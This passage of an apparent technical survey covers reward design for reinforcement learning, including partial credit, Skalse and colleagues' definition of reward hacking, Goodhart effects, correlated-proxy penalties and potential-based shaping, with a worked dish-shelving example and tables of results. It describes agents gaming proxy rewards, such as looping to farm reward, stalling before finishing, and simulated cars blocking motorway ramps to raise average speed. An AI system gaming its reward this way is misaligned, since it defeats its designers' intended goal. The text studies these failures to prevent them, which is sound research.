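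The guarantee fails if a finished task doesn't receive full marks. This can happen when a designer rewards milestones along one known solution and the agent finds a shortcut that skips some of them. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), which rewards language models for intermediate results in their reasoning, gives full credit for any milestone that a later one makes obsolete. As a result, only policies that always reach the goal receive the maximum reward.

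### Paying for the current score at every step

Now suppose the robot receives its current score at every step, and the episode ends as soon as all five dishes are on the shelf. With four in place, it can shelve the last dish for a reward of 1, after which nothing more arrives. Or it can wait and collect 0.8 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting forever is worth

0.8 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = 80

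A time limit hardly helps, since two steps of waiting already bring in 1.592.

The score correctly ranks five dishes above four, but finishing ends the rewards. A completion bonus would have to exceed 79 to make finishing at once the better choice. The designer could also let the episode continue after completion, so that five dishes earn 1 per step indefinitely, which is worth 100. Subtracting 1 from every reward also works, because waiting with four dishes then earns −0.2 per step, or −20 in total, while finishing earns 0.

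Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that subtracting a constant leaves the best policies unchanged if all attempts from a given state last equally long, but not in typical tasks where a goal or failure ends the episode. For example, if breaking a dish also ends the episode, a robot with an empty shelf may lose less by breaking one immediately than by doing the work.

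### Paying only for increases

If rises in the score earn reward and falls cost nothing, the robot gains nothing by waiting. But as with the gear that it could remove and replace, it can move a single dish on and off the shelf and earn 0.2 every second step:

0.2 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.2/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 10

Shelving all five earns at most 1. Well-known failures with a simulated bicycle and a racing boat involved loops of this kind.

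The incentive to exploit the loop depends on how long the loop takes. If each move of a dish takes 50 steps, the loop yields a reward only every 100 steps and is worth about 0.32, while shelving all five dishes at the same pace is worth about 0.47. The same loop can therefore be not worth exploiting at one discount factor and the best policy at another.

Knox gives an example in which an agent crossing a grid earns 1 for each step towards the goal. The return is the number of those steps, so the agent can increase it by stepping away and coming back, and has no reason to reach the goal. If the agent instead receives −1 per step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the time taken, so maximising the return minimises the time, as the designer wanted.

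Subtracting reward for lost progress, as BEHAVIOR's training reward does, removes most of what a robot can gain by making progress and then undoing it. Ma and colleagues do the same without discounting, so the rewards sum to zero whenever the robot returns to where it started. With discounting, a small gain remains, because the robot receives 0.2 now and loses only 0.198 a step later. Potential-based shaping adjusts the rewards to remove this remainder.

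Knox recommends finding such faults by comparing the returns of two behaviours that everyone would rank the same way. Seven of nine published reward functions for autonomous driving gave a higher return to a drive that crashed halfway than to leaving the car parked. Comparing gambles also helps. Suppose a successful drive earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. The three outcomes are in the right order, but a policy that crashes on one drive in ten and succeeds on the rest averages 4, which ranks it above staying parked.

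### When two rewards never disagree

Testing pairs of behaviours can expose a bad reward but can't show that none of the untested pairs is in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy reward is free of such reversals altogether. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

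J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no two such policies exist, the pair of rewards is *unhackable*. Ties don't count as reversals. A and B show that the pair is hackable when success is the true reward and the share of dishes is the proxy.

Their main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. On this set, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant reward, but the theorem allows identical rankings too.)

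Neither exception leaves room for partial credit in the total return. An agent learns nothing from a constant return. A reward that ranks policies exactly as the success rate does must give the same return to every policy that never succeeds, so among those policies it can't rank four dishes above none. Potential-based shaping works within this limit by guiding the agent with intermediate rewards that cancel out over the episode.

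The dish task shows how these reversals arise. Suppose the robot has one policy that always shelves all five dishes and another that shelves none, and at the start it picks the first with probability λ and the second otherwise. Its success rate and average share of dishes shelved then both equal λ. Policy A has a success rate of 0 and an average share of 0.8, so any mixture with λ between 0 and 0.8 has a higher success rate than A but a lower average share. Policy B matches the mixture with λ = 0.7 on both measures.

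The reversal disappears only when A earns no credit for four dishes. If A earned even 0.01, a mixture with λ = 0.005 would still succeed more often than A but score lower.

The general argument has the same form. If two rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Every other policy has the same true return as some mixture of these two, and the same proxy return as some mixture. If those mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them has a higher return than the policy under one reward and a lower return under the other. Unhackability rules this out, so the mixtures must always be the same, and both rewards rank all policies identically.

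This argument requires an agent that remembers the coin toss, which a policy that reacts only to the current state can't do. In a corridor, for example, tossing a coin once and sticking to a direction is very different from tossing it again at every step. For policies without memory, Skalse and colleagues use *visit counts*, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying each count by its reward and adding the results gives the return, so the return is linear in the counts. Small changes to a policy can move its counts in any direction that the task's dynamics permit. Therefore, unless both returns rise in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

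### Smaller sets of policies

Training never visits every policy, but reversals can occur even among policies that a sensible algorithm might produce. Skalse and colleagues found that the theorem still applies to two restricted sets of policies. One contains only policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, and the other contains only policies that choose a single action almost all the time in each state. Both sets still allow every action probability to vary a little, which is all the proof requires.

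The result changes for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies in a finite task. If the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line, there is always a proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, yet never reverses its ranking of two policies. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses some pair of policies. Before the pair reverses, the two policies must tie, and a tie isn't a reversal. The original theorem left out the condition on visit counts, a small gap that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects.

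The share of dishes shelved is such a proxy if nothing in the task is random and all attempts last equally long. Each deterministic policy then always shelves the same number of dishes, and one that shelves five never scores below one that shelves fewer. This guarantee no longer holds if the robot makes random choices or a stack sometimes falls. Policy-gradient training relies on policies that choose randomly, so the result doesn't cover the policies it searches.

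Even without randomness, the weights matter. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot cleans some of three rooms:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom beat kitchen alone |

Equal weights are therefore safe here when the conditions are of roughly similar importance, but not when one matters more than two others combined.

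### Is the definition too strict?

Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and even if training never comes near either policy. Skalse and colleagues call this definition "arguably too strict". It also treats undervaluing a good behaviour the same as overvaluing a bad one. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They suggest that later work could ignore reversals below some margin, or count how many pairs of policies the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

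Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive". This seems right if the definition is meant to help designers choose between rewards, because it puts nearly all of them in the same category. The theorem is still useful because it rules out the possibility that carefully chosen weights could make partial credit safe under any amount of training. The remaining options are to limit the training or to keep it near behaviour for which the proxy works.

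### Stopping early

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated small tasks, such as grids and trees, and drew random pairs of rewards for each. One reward in each pair was the true reward, and blends of the two were the proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the rewards were random rather than written by designers, this figure can't be used as an estimate for partial credit, but it shows that optimising a hackable proxy often doesn't produce this rise and fall.

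They explain the drop geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward corresponds to a direction in this space. Training on the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, and then along that face. If the angle between the two rewards is below 90°, the true reward rises at first. After the path bends at a face, increasing the proxy reward further may lower the true reward.

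This suggests a stopping rule. If the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction. For θ = 30°, the threshold is half the straight-line gain. Beyond that point, at least one reward that could be the true one, given what the designer knows, would begin to fall.

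The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task. It also doesn't protect against a drop if the true angle is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

With partial credit, a designer usually has a simpler option. Because the completion condition is known, the designer can measure the success rate during training and keep the version of the policy with the highest rate. This helps if the policy drifts from B to A, but not if training moves it toward A from the start and the success rate never rises.

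### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a *reference policy*, such as a model of human driving. This reflects how people choose proxies. A traffic engineer might reward average speed because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulation, the trained cars blocked the motorway entrances, which raised the average speed but could leave drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

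Under this definition, whether the dish robot is reward hacking depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy shelves all five dishes 30% of the time and training turns it into A, that is reward hacking, because the success rate falls to 0%. If the reference policy never succeeds, the same change isn't reward hacking, because the success rate was already 0%.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

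true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. A policy that keeps to half of the reference policy's visits has a χ² of 1, and one that keeps to a fifth has a χ² of 4. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when χ² is 1. When χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so it no longer rules out a loss.

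The formula suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
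| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model trained on human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalty turned a loss into a gain in every case, but these results use the best penalty strength, and finding it requires measuring the true reward. Staying close to the reference policy can also limit how much true reward the agent earns. In the pandemic simulation, training directly on the true reward reached −2.65, far above the −11.17 reached by training on the penalised proxy.

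Later work builds on the same definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected rewards aren't hackable in this weaker sense. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, rather than against a single proxy.

Partial credit correlates weakly with full success when success is rare. If a task has ten independent conditions and the reference policy meets each one half the time, the correlation between the share of conditions met and full success is only about 0.10 across finished attempts. If the policy meets each condition 90% of the time, the correlation is about 0.77. For a policy that never succeeds, the correlation is undefined because the true reward doesn't vary. The guarantee is therefore strongest for an agent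 that already succeeds fairly often, and such an agent could also learn from the sparse reward.

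## What theory says about paying for progress without changing the best behaviour

One way to contain the damage that partial credit can do is to limit training or keep the agent's policy near a reference policy. Another is to choose extra rewards that add up to the same total whatever the agent does, so that they can guide it from step to step without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved which rewards have this property in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, and the theory of shaping rewards still builds on their result.

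### Rewards that cancel

The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus a shaping reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaping reward is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. For the dish robot, an obvious potential is the share of dishes on the shelf. With γ = 0.99, shelving a fourth dish earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.192.

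Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) by arriving in s₁ and loses γΦ(s₁) by leaving it. The same happens for every state between the start and the end, so the sum is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt never ends and the potentials stay within fixed limits, γⁿ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel in every attempt and therefore on average.

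The argument holds even if Φ is not a sensible measure of progress. A designer could assign the potentials at random without changing the best policy. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, adds that the result also covers nearly optimal policies, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return without shaping falls exactly 0.05 short with shaping.

### Loops and the missing gamma

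A robot that puts one dish on an empty shelf gets a reward of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. Taking the dish off again gives a reward of −0.2, which becomes −0.198 after one step of discounting, so the two rewards sum to zero.

The total isn't zero from other starting points. With four dishes on the shelf, removing one and replacing it earns about −0.016. Standing still for two steps earns the same, because each step with a potential of 0.8 earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.008. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects the common claim that loops generate no shaping reward. Single steps around a loop can earn a positive amount. The theorem guarantees only that no policy can raise its total return by looping.

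Leaving out γ brings back the small gain from undoing progress, and the gain grows with the delay. A robot that removes a dish one step after shelving it keeps 0.002, but one that waits 100 steps keeps about 0.127. Rewriting the formula without γ shows why:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is the correct shaping reward. The remaining term gives the robot an extra reward of 1% of its current score at every step, which is a weak form of the reward that made it so worthwhile to wait with four dishes. BEHAVIOR's training reward omits γ, so it gives an agent that discounts later rewards a slight incentive to hold a high score for a long time. When γ = 1, the extra term is zero and the two formulas agree.

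### What the converse does and doesn't rule out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward depends only on the old state, the action and the new state, and no choice of Φ produces it, then for some environment dynamics and task reward, adding it makes a wrong policy the best one.

This is because, without potentials, the total shaping reward for getting from one state to another can depend on the route. Someone can then construct an environment where the agent must choose between two such routes and the task reward slightly favours the one with less shaping reward. The added shaping reward makes the agent prefer the worse route.

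Despite the converse, other shaping rewards can still be safe in some tasks. A fixed penalty per step, for example, is harmless when all attempts last equally long, but a designer has to know something about the task to be sure of this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task, which is larger than the set that is safe in all tasks.

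The guarantee does not cover one-time bonuses, which are common. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, notes that a milestone bonus can change which attempts score higher even if the agent can collect it only once. For instance, a robot that always shelves four dishes would still score 0.8.

A designer can make the theorem apply to milestones by adding a record of them to the state, much as a reward machine adds its current stage. The share of milestones reached then depends only on the state, so it can serve as a potential. Bahrpeyma classifies potentials over the stages of a reward machine as fixed potentials on an enlarged state, so the original theorem covers them. But the shaping reward must include γ, and the agent can't keep the credit when the episode ends.

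### Setting the potential to zero at the end

When an episode ends after n steps, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows with a small example that this can change which policy is best. An agent can end the episode in one state for a reward of 100 or in another for a reward of 0. If the designer gives the first state a potential of 10 and the second a potential of 1,000, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the second ending scores higher for any γ above about 0.1.

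The same thing happens with dishes. Suppose the robot shelves one dish per step and the episode stops after the fourth. If the final potential stays at 0.8, the robot keeps 0.8 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.77, for an unfinished task.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state an episode stops. Here is a successful attempt under that rule, with a task reward of 1 for completion:

| Step | Dishes on the shelf | Shaping reward | Task reward | Total |
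|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 → 1 | 0.198 | 0 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 1 → 2 | 0.196 | 0 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 2 → 3 | 0.194 | 0 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 3 → 4 | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 |
| 5 | 4 → 5, episode ends | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The robot receives about a fifth of the reward for each dish, but the discounted total is 0.961, the same as the sparse reward alone would give for success on the fifth step. If the episode ends at step 5 with only four dishes on the shelf, the reward for the last step is −0.8 and the total is zero.

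This ranks the policies correctly again. Without discounting, a policy that always shelves four dishes now averages 0, while one that shelves all five a quarter of the time and none the rest of the time averages 0.25. If the final potentials had been kept, the four-dish policy would have scored higher, at 0.77 compared with about 0.48.

The rule also removes the incentive to wait. With four dishes in place, waiting forever gives a total reward of −0.8, while finishing immediately gives 0.2. The difference is 1, the same as under the sparse reward.

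If the discount factor γ were 1, the potential could be any constant, as long as it was the same at every ending. With discounting, a positive constant would reward the agent for ending the episode sooner, and a negative one would reward it for ending later.

According to Grześ, the rule applies to time limits too, since an episode that runs out of time also ends in some state. This matters less in longer episodes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, leave the potential in place at their 324-step limit. By then γⁿ is about 0.04, so a robot that ran out of time with four dishes on the shelf would keep only 0.03. With a limit of 20 steps, it would keep 0.65.

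### Credit that lasts is outside the theorem

Under these conditions, all failed attempts from the same starting state have the same total return, so potential-based shaping can't give lasting credit for unfinished work. It can reward the agent for shelving the fourth dish, but it must take that reward back if the agent never shelves the fifth. A designer who thinks ending with four dishes shelved is better than ending with none has to put that preference into the task reward and accept that the agent may pursue partial credit at the expense of full success.

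The restriction also explains why this kind of shaping doesn't help when a language model gives a single scored answer. If the whole answer counts as one step, the shaping reward is γ × 0 minus the potential of the prompt. Every answer to that prompt receives the same amount, which group-relative training removes when it subtracts the group's mean. If the designer instead gives finished answers different potentials, such as the fraction of tests each one passes, the result is ordinary partial credit, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the best behaviour stays the same.

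Dividing the answer into steps doesn't help if the algorithm reinforces every token with the total reward, because the shaping rewards still cancel in the total. Shaping rewards can make a difference only if the algorithm treats rewards at different steps separately.

*PhysEDA* (2026) describes a related case, in which an agent places circuit components one at a time on an empty layout. The starting potential is the same for every attempt, so the baseline in policy-gradient training subtracts it out, and the remaining correction depends only on the final layout. By Grześ's formula, this correction can change which layout scores best unless all finished layouts have the same potential.

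### Shaping as a first guess

Shaping rewards can help an agent learn even if they add up to a constant. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains precisely why this happens in Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate for the state and action just visited a fraction of the way towards the reward r plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

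Consider two learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with zeros throughout its table. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its initial estimate for every action in state s is Φ(s). After the first step, the learner with shaping finds an error of

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ × 0 − 0

and the learner without shaping finds an error of

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The errors are equal, so both tables change by the same amount. Wiewiora proves by induction that this stays true as long as both learners have the same experiences. Their estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so both learners rank the actions identically. They behave the same under any rule that depends only on the differences between estimates, such as always taking the action with the highest estimate, with or without occasional random moves.

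For the dish robot, shaping by the share of dishes is therefore the same as starting with a value estimate of 0.8 for a state with four dishes on the shelf. Experience corrects the estimate, so a poor potential doesn't change what the agent eventually learns. The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. Klassen points out that the best possible shaped return from every state would then be zero, so the agent would have no long-term values left to estimate.

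The equivalence holds exactly when estimates are stored in a table, and Wiewiora extends it to several related algorithms. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for neural networks or for every learning rule.

Shaping does even less for the simplest policy-gradient method. With a final potential of zero, it changes the return Gₜ that follows an action to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ). Because Φ(sₜ) depends on the state but not on the action, it acts as another baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. Shaping may make the updates more or less noisy, but if no attempt has ever succeeded, it doesn't indicate how to improve the policy.

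Many practical algorithms also train a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each state, and use its estimates before the episode ends. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that if the critic has fully adjusted to the shaping rewards, its estimates are lower by exactly Φ(s) and the policy receives the same updates as it would without shaping. Shaping can therefore help such an algorithm only while the critic is still adjusting.

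### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on, for instance by replacing a rough measure of progress with a learned one. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that the guarantee survives if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

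Here t and t′ are the times of arrival in the old and the new state. Suppose the potential of a state with four dishes rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while the robot is in it. The robot received 0.8 on arrival, so it must lose 0.8 on leaving. If the software subtracted the new value, 0.9, the terms would no longer cancel.

The result holds even if the potential never converges, which Devlin and Kudenko demonstrate with random potentials that keep changing throughout training. They also prove that Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds when the potential changes during training, because a table filled in beforehand can't include later changes.

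Current methods use this freedom in different ways. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate of a state's value as the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on the same theorem to keep improving its potential throughout training.

Many algorithms save past steps and learn from them repeatedly, which requires extra care if the potential changes. Bahrpeyma explains that combining a saved potential for the old state with a newly computed one for the new state breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both with the current potential restores it, but the agent then learns from a slightly different reward each time the potential changes.

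### Turning any advice into a potential

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to assign numbers to states. An adviser might want to reward every move to the right without knowing what potential would have that effect. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential. The agent learns a second table of values, Φ(s, a), from the advice with its sign reversed, and uses this table as a changing potential. Once the table has settled, the shaping reward equals the original advice on average.

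Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid, where the adviser rewarded moves to the right and down, towards the goal. Giving the agent these rewards directly sent it into a loop and worsened its performance, but when it received them through the learned potential, it reached the goal sooner than an agent with no advice. They concluded that the method was safe for any advice, provided the second table started at zero.

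Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in this conclusion. A potential that depends on the action shifts the estimates for different actions by different amounts, so the agent has to add the potential back before choosing. The original proof added back only the initial potential, which was zero. Behboudian and colleagues show that this is correct only for the first step, after which the agent must add back the current potential.

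Suppose moving right is truly worth 1.0 and moving left 0.9, but the adviser favours moving left, so the learned potentials are 0 for right and −0.5 for left. Subtracting the potentials from the true values gives shaped values of 1.0 for right and 1.4 for left, so the agent goes left. If it adds the potentials back, it recovers the true values and goes right.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem on a grid of four squares, using advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The agent that used the original method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. The original experiments had used only helpful advice, so they couldn't reveal this.

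The corrected method found the best route, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent that received no advice. As the potential for a recommended action becomes more negative, the agent adds back a penalty larger than the shaping rewards have so far offset, which discourages the recommended action.

Behboudian and colleagues propose an alternative that leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns the value of the advice separately, lets it influence the choice of actions, and gradually reduces that influence to zero. This method sped up learning when the advice was good and still found the best route when it was bad. In the small grid, however, they reduced the influence ten times as fast for the bad adviser as for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would find it harder to choose that rate.

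### Equal optima, unequal training

The shaping theorem compares the returns of policies and does not cover how quickly an algorithm finds a good one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by directing exploration away from useful states. Because training time is finite, an agent may end up with a much worse policy under one potential than under another, even though the best policy is the same under both.

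Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this in 160 training runs. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the only opening in a line of wall or lava, and it could see only a small area around itself. They trained it with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm with a critic. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and another on the length of the shortest open path. Both satisfied the theorem up to the small remainder at the time limit. For comparison, they also tested a bonus for getting closer to the goal in a straight line, with no penalty for moving away. The table gives the success rate averaged over training, for agents that could see a 7 × 7 or a 5 × 5 area:

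| Reward | Lava, 7 × 7 | Lava, 5 × 5 | Wall, 7 × 7 | Wall, 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse only | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| With straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| With shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| With bonus for approaching only | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

The one-sided bonus failed in all 20 runs, as expected from the theory of loops. In the lava task, the agent's main difficulty was finding the opening. The shortest-path potential helped, but the straight-line potential often led the agent to the wrong part of the barrier. In the wall task, agents already learned well from the sparse reward, so there was little for shaping to improve.

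Because both potentials were negative distances, the rule about final potentials meant that ending an episode raised the potential to zero, even if the agent ended it by stepping into lava. Under the straight-line potential, stepping into lava halfway to the goal earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy. But with the 7 × 7 view, 53% of early training episodes ended in lava under the straight-line potential, compared with 23% under the sparse reward.

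In the wall task with the smaller view, all ten runs with the sparse reward learned to reach the goal, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never did and went round in loops instead. This seemed likely to be because a negative potential gives the agent a small positive reward for every step it stays away from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to the potential everywhere except at the end, which turned that reward into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

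Potentials may have advantages besides faster learning. In tests on a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that they barely sped up training but made the results much less sensitive to the size of the shaping rewards.

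## What theory says about learning speed, with its first tests

In the lava and wall tasks, training went very differently under different potentials, even though none of them changed which policy was best. Explaining such differences requires a theory of how an agent learns from its rewards, and how it learns depends on the algorithm. An agent that explores a task step by step can learn much faster with a good intermediate reward. When a language model receives a single score for each answer, partial credit can speed up training or make it stall.

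### How far ahead an agent must look

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, define the *reward horizon*, H, as the number of decisions an agent must make before it can tell from its rewards whether the first decision was right. If H is 1, the reward for a single step is enough to identify the best action. If the agent receives nothing until the task ends, H can be as long as the task.

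Suppose the robot needs three decisions to shelve a dish, each with four options, and nothing in the task is random. Five dishes then take 15 decisions. If the robot earns a reward only for shelving all five, it has to search among 4¹⁵ sequences of decisions, or about 1.07 billion. If it earns a reward for each dish, it needs to look only three decisions ahead, which means 4³ = 64 sequences. Trying all 64 from each of the 15 states along the way takes 960 trials.

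Roughly, Laud and DeJong's algorithm tries every policy of length H from a given state often enough to tell which is best, then fixes the first action of that policy and marks the state as known. Fixing the early actions makes the agent reach later states more often, so those become known in turn. The algorithm stops after enough consecutive episodes visit only known states.

The number of policies it must compare at each state is at most

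k^(H−1) × |A|^H

where |A| is the number of actions and k is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. The cost therefore grows exponentially with the horizon. But the total number of states in the task doesn't matter. What matters is the size of the *critical region*, which consists of the states that a near-optimal policy is reasonably likely to visit. Adding a thousand rooms that the robot never needs to enter wouldn't slow this algorithm down.

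Randomness adds to the cost. To tell which of two policies is better, the agent must try each one about

n = z² × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/(μ₁ − μ₂)²

times. Here μ₁ and μ₂ are their average returns, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, and z depends on the acceptable chance of error (about 1.64 for 5%). Halving the difference between the averages quadruples the number of trials. An intermediate reward that arrives early is therefore of little use if good and bad actions earn almost the same amount. For this reason, Laud and DeJong's definition of the horizon also requires the returns to differ enough relative to their noise.

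The definition excludes misleading rewards too, because the action that looks best over H decisions must also be best for the whole task. If a dish in the middle of the shelf leaves no room for the other four, putting it there looks good over three decisions, and the robot must look much further ahead to discover the mistake. The straight-line potential in the lava task had a similar flaw, because it penalised the agent for moving away from the goal to reach the opening. By contrast, a potential equal to the true value of each state shortens the horizon to 1.

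Few practical algorithms try every short policy, and Laud and DeJong acknowledge that the horizon's effect on conventional methods is hard to analyse. They support the idea with a brief experiment in which ordinary Q-learning also benefited from a shorter horizon.

### Ruling out states without visiting them

A good shaping reward can also reduce the number of states worth exploring. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) analyses a modified version of UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. The bonus makes the algorithm keep returning to unfamiliar parts of the task until it has evidence that they are poor. The modified version uses the shaping reward to adjust these bonuses and to limit the value estimates.

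Suppose the designer's guesses about values are never wrong by more than a factor of two. If the guess is 0.5 for one corridor and 0.1 for another, the first corridor is worth at least 0.25 and the second at most 0.2, so the agent can save time by skipping the second corridor and everything behind it. But if the guesses are less accurate than the designer believed, the agent could skip the better corridor.

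Gupta and colleagues prove an upper bound on the algorithm's *regret*, the total reward it loses by having to learn instead of acting optimally from the start. With shaping, this bound depends less on the number of states and the length of the task. How much it improves depends on the task and the quality of the shaping reward, and the agent eventually performs as well as it would without shaping.

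These two results help explain why shaping can work so well in mazes and robot tasks, but they don't carry over directly to a language model trained with a policy gradient on one score per answer. Such a model learns from the answers it happens to write, and the ones it writes most often have the most influence. It doesn't seek out unfamiliar answers.

### How a common answer attracts probability

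Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out what this influence does to partial credit. In their model, the policy gives each possible answer a numerical preference, and a softmax function turns the preferences into probabilities. In the simplest case, where training on one answer has no direct effect on the preferences for the others, the preference for answer y changes at the rate

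π(y) × (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the answer's probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. The rate is thus the answer's probability times its advantage, so an answer with a small advantage can gain probability faster than one with a large advantage if the model writes it much more often.

Suppose a prompt contains two constraints and the model has three possible answers. The first meets both constraints, the second meets one and the third meets neither. The table shows one training step of size 1 under each reward:

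| Reward | Constraints met | Starting probability | Reward for the answer | Advantage | Probability × advantage | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Both | 0.02 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.0118 | 0.0194 |
| Partial credit | One | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.0702 | 0.8036 |
| Partial credit | Neither | 0.20 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.0820 | 0.1770 |
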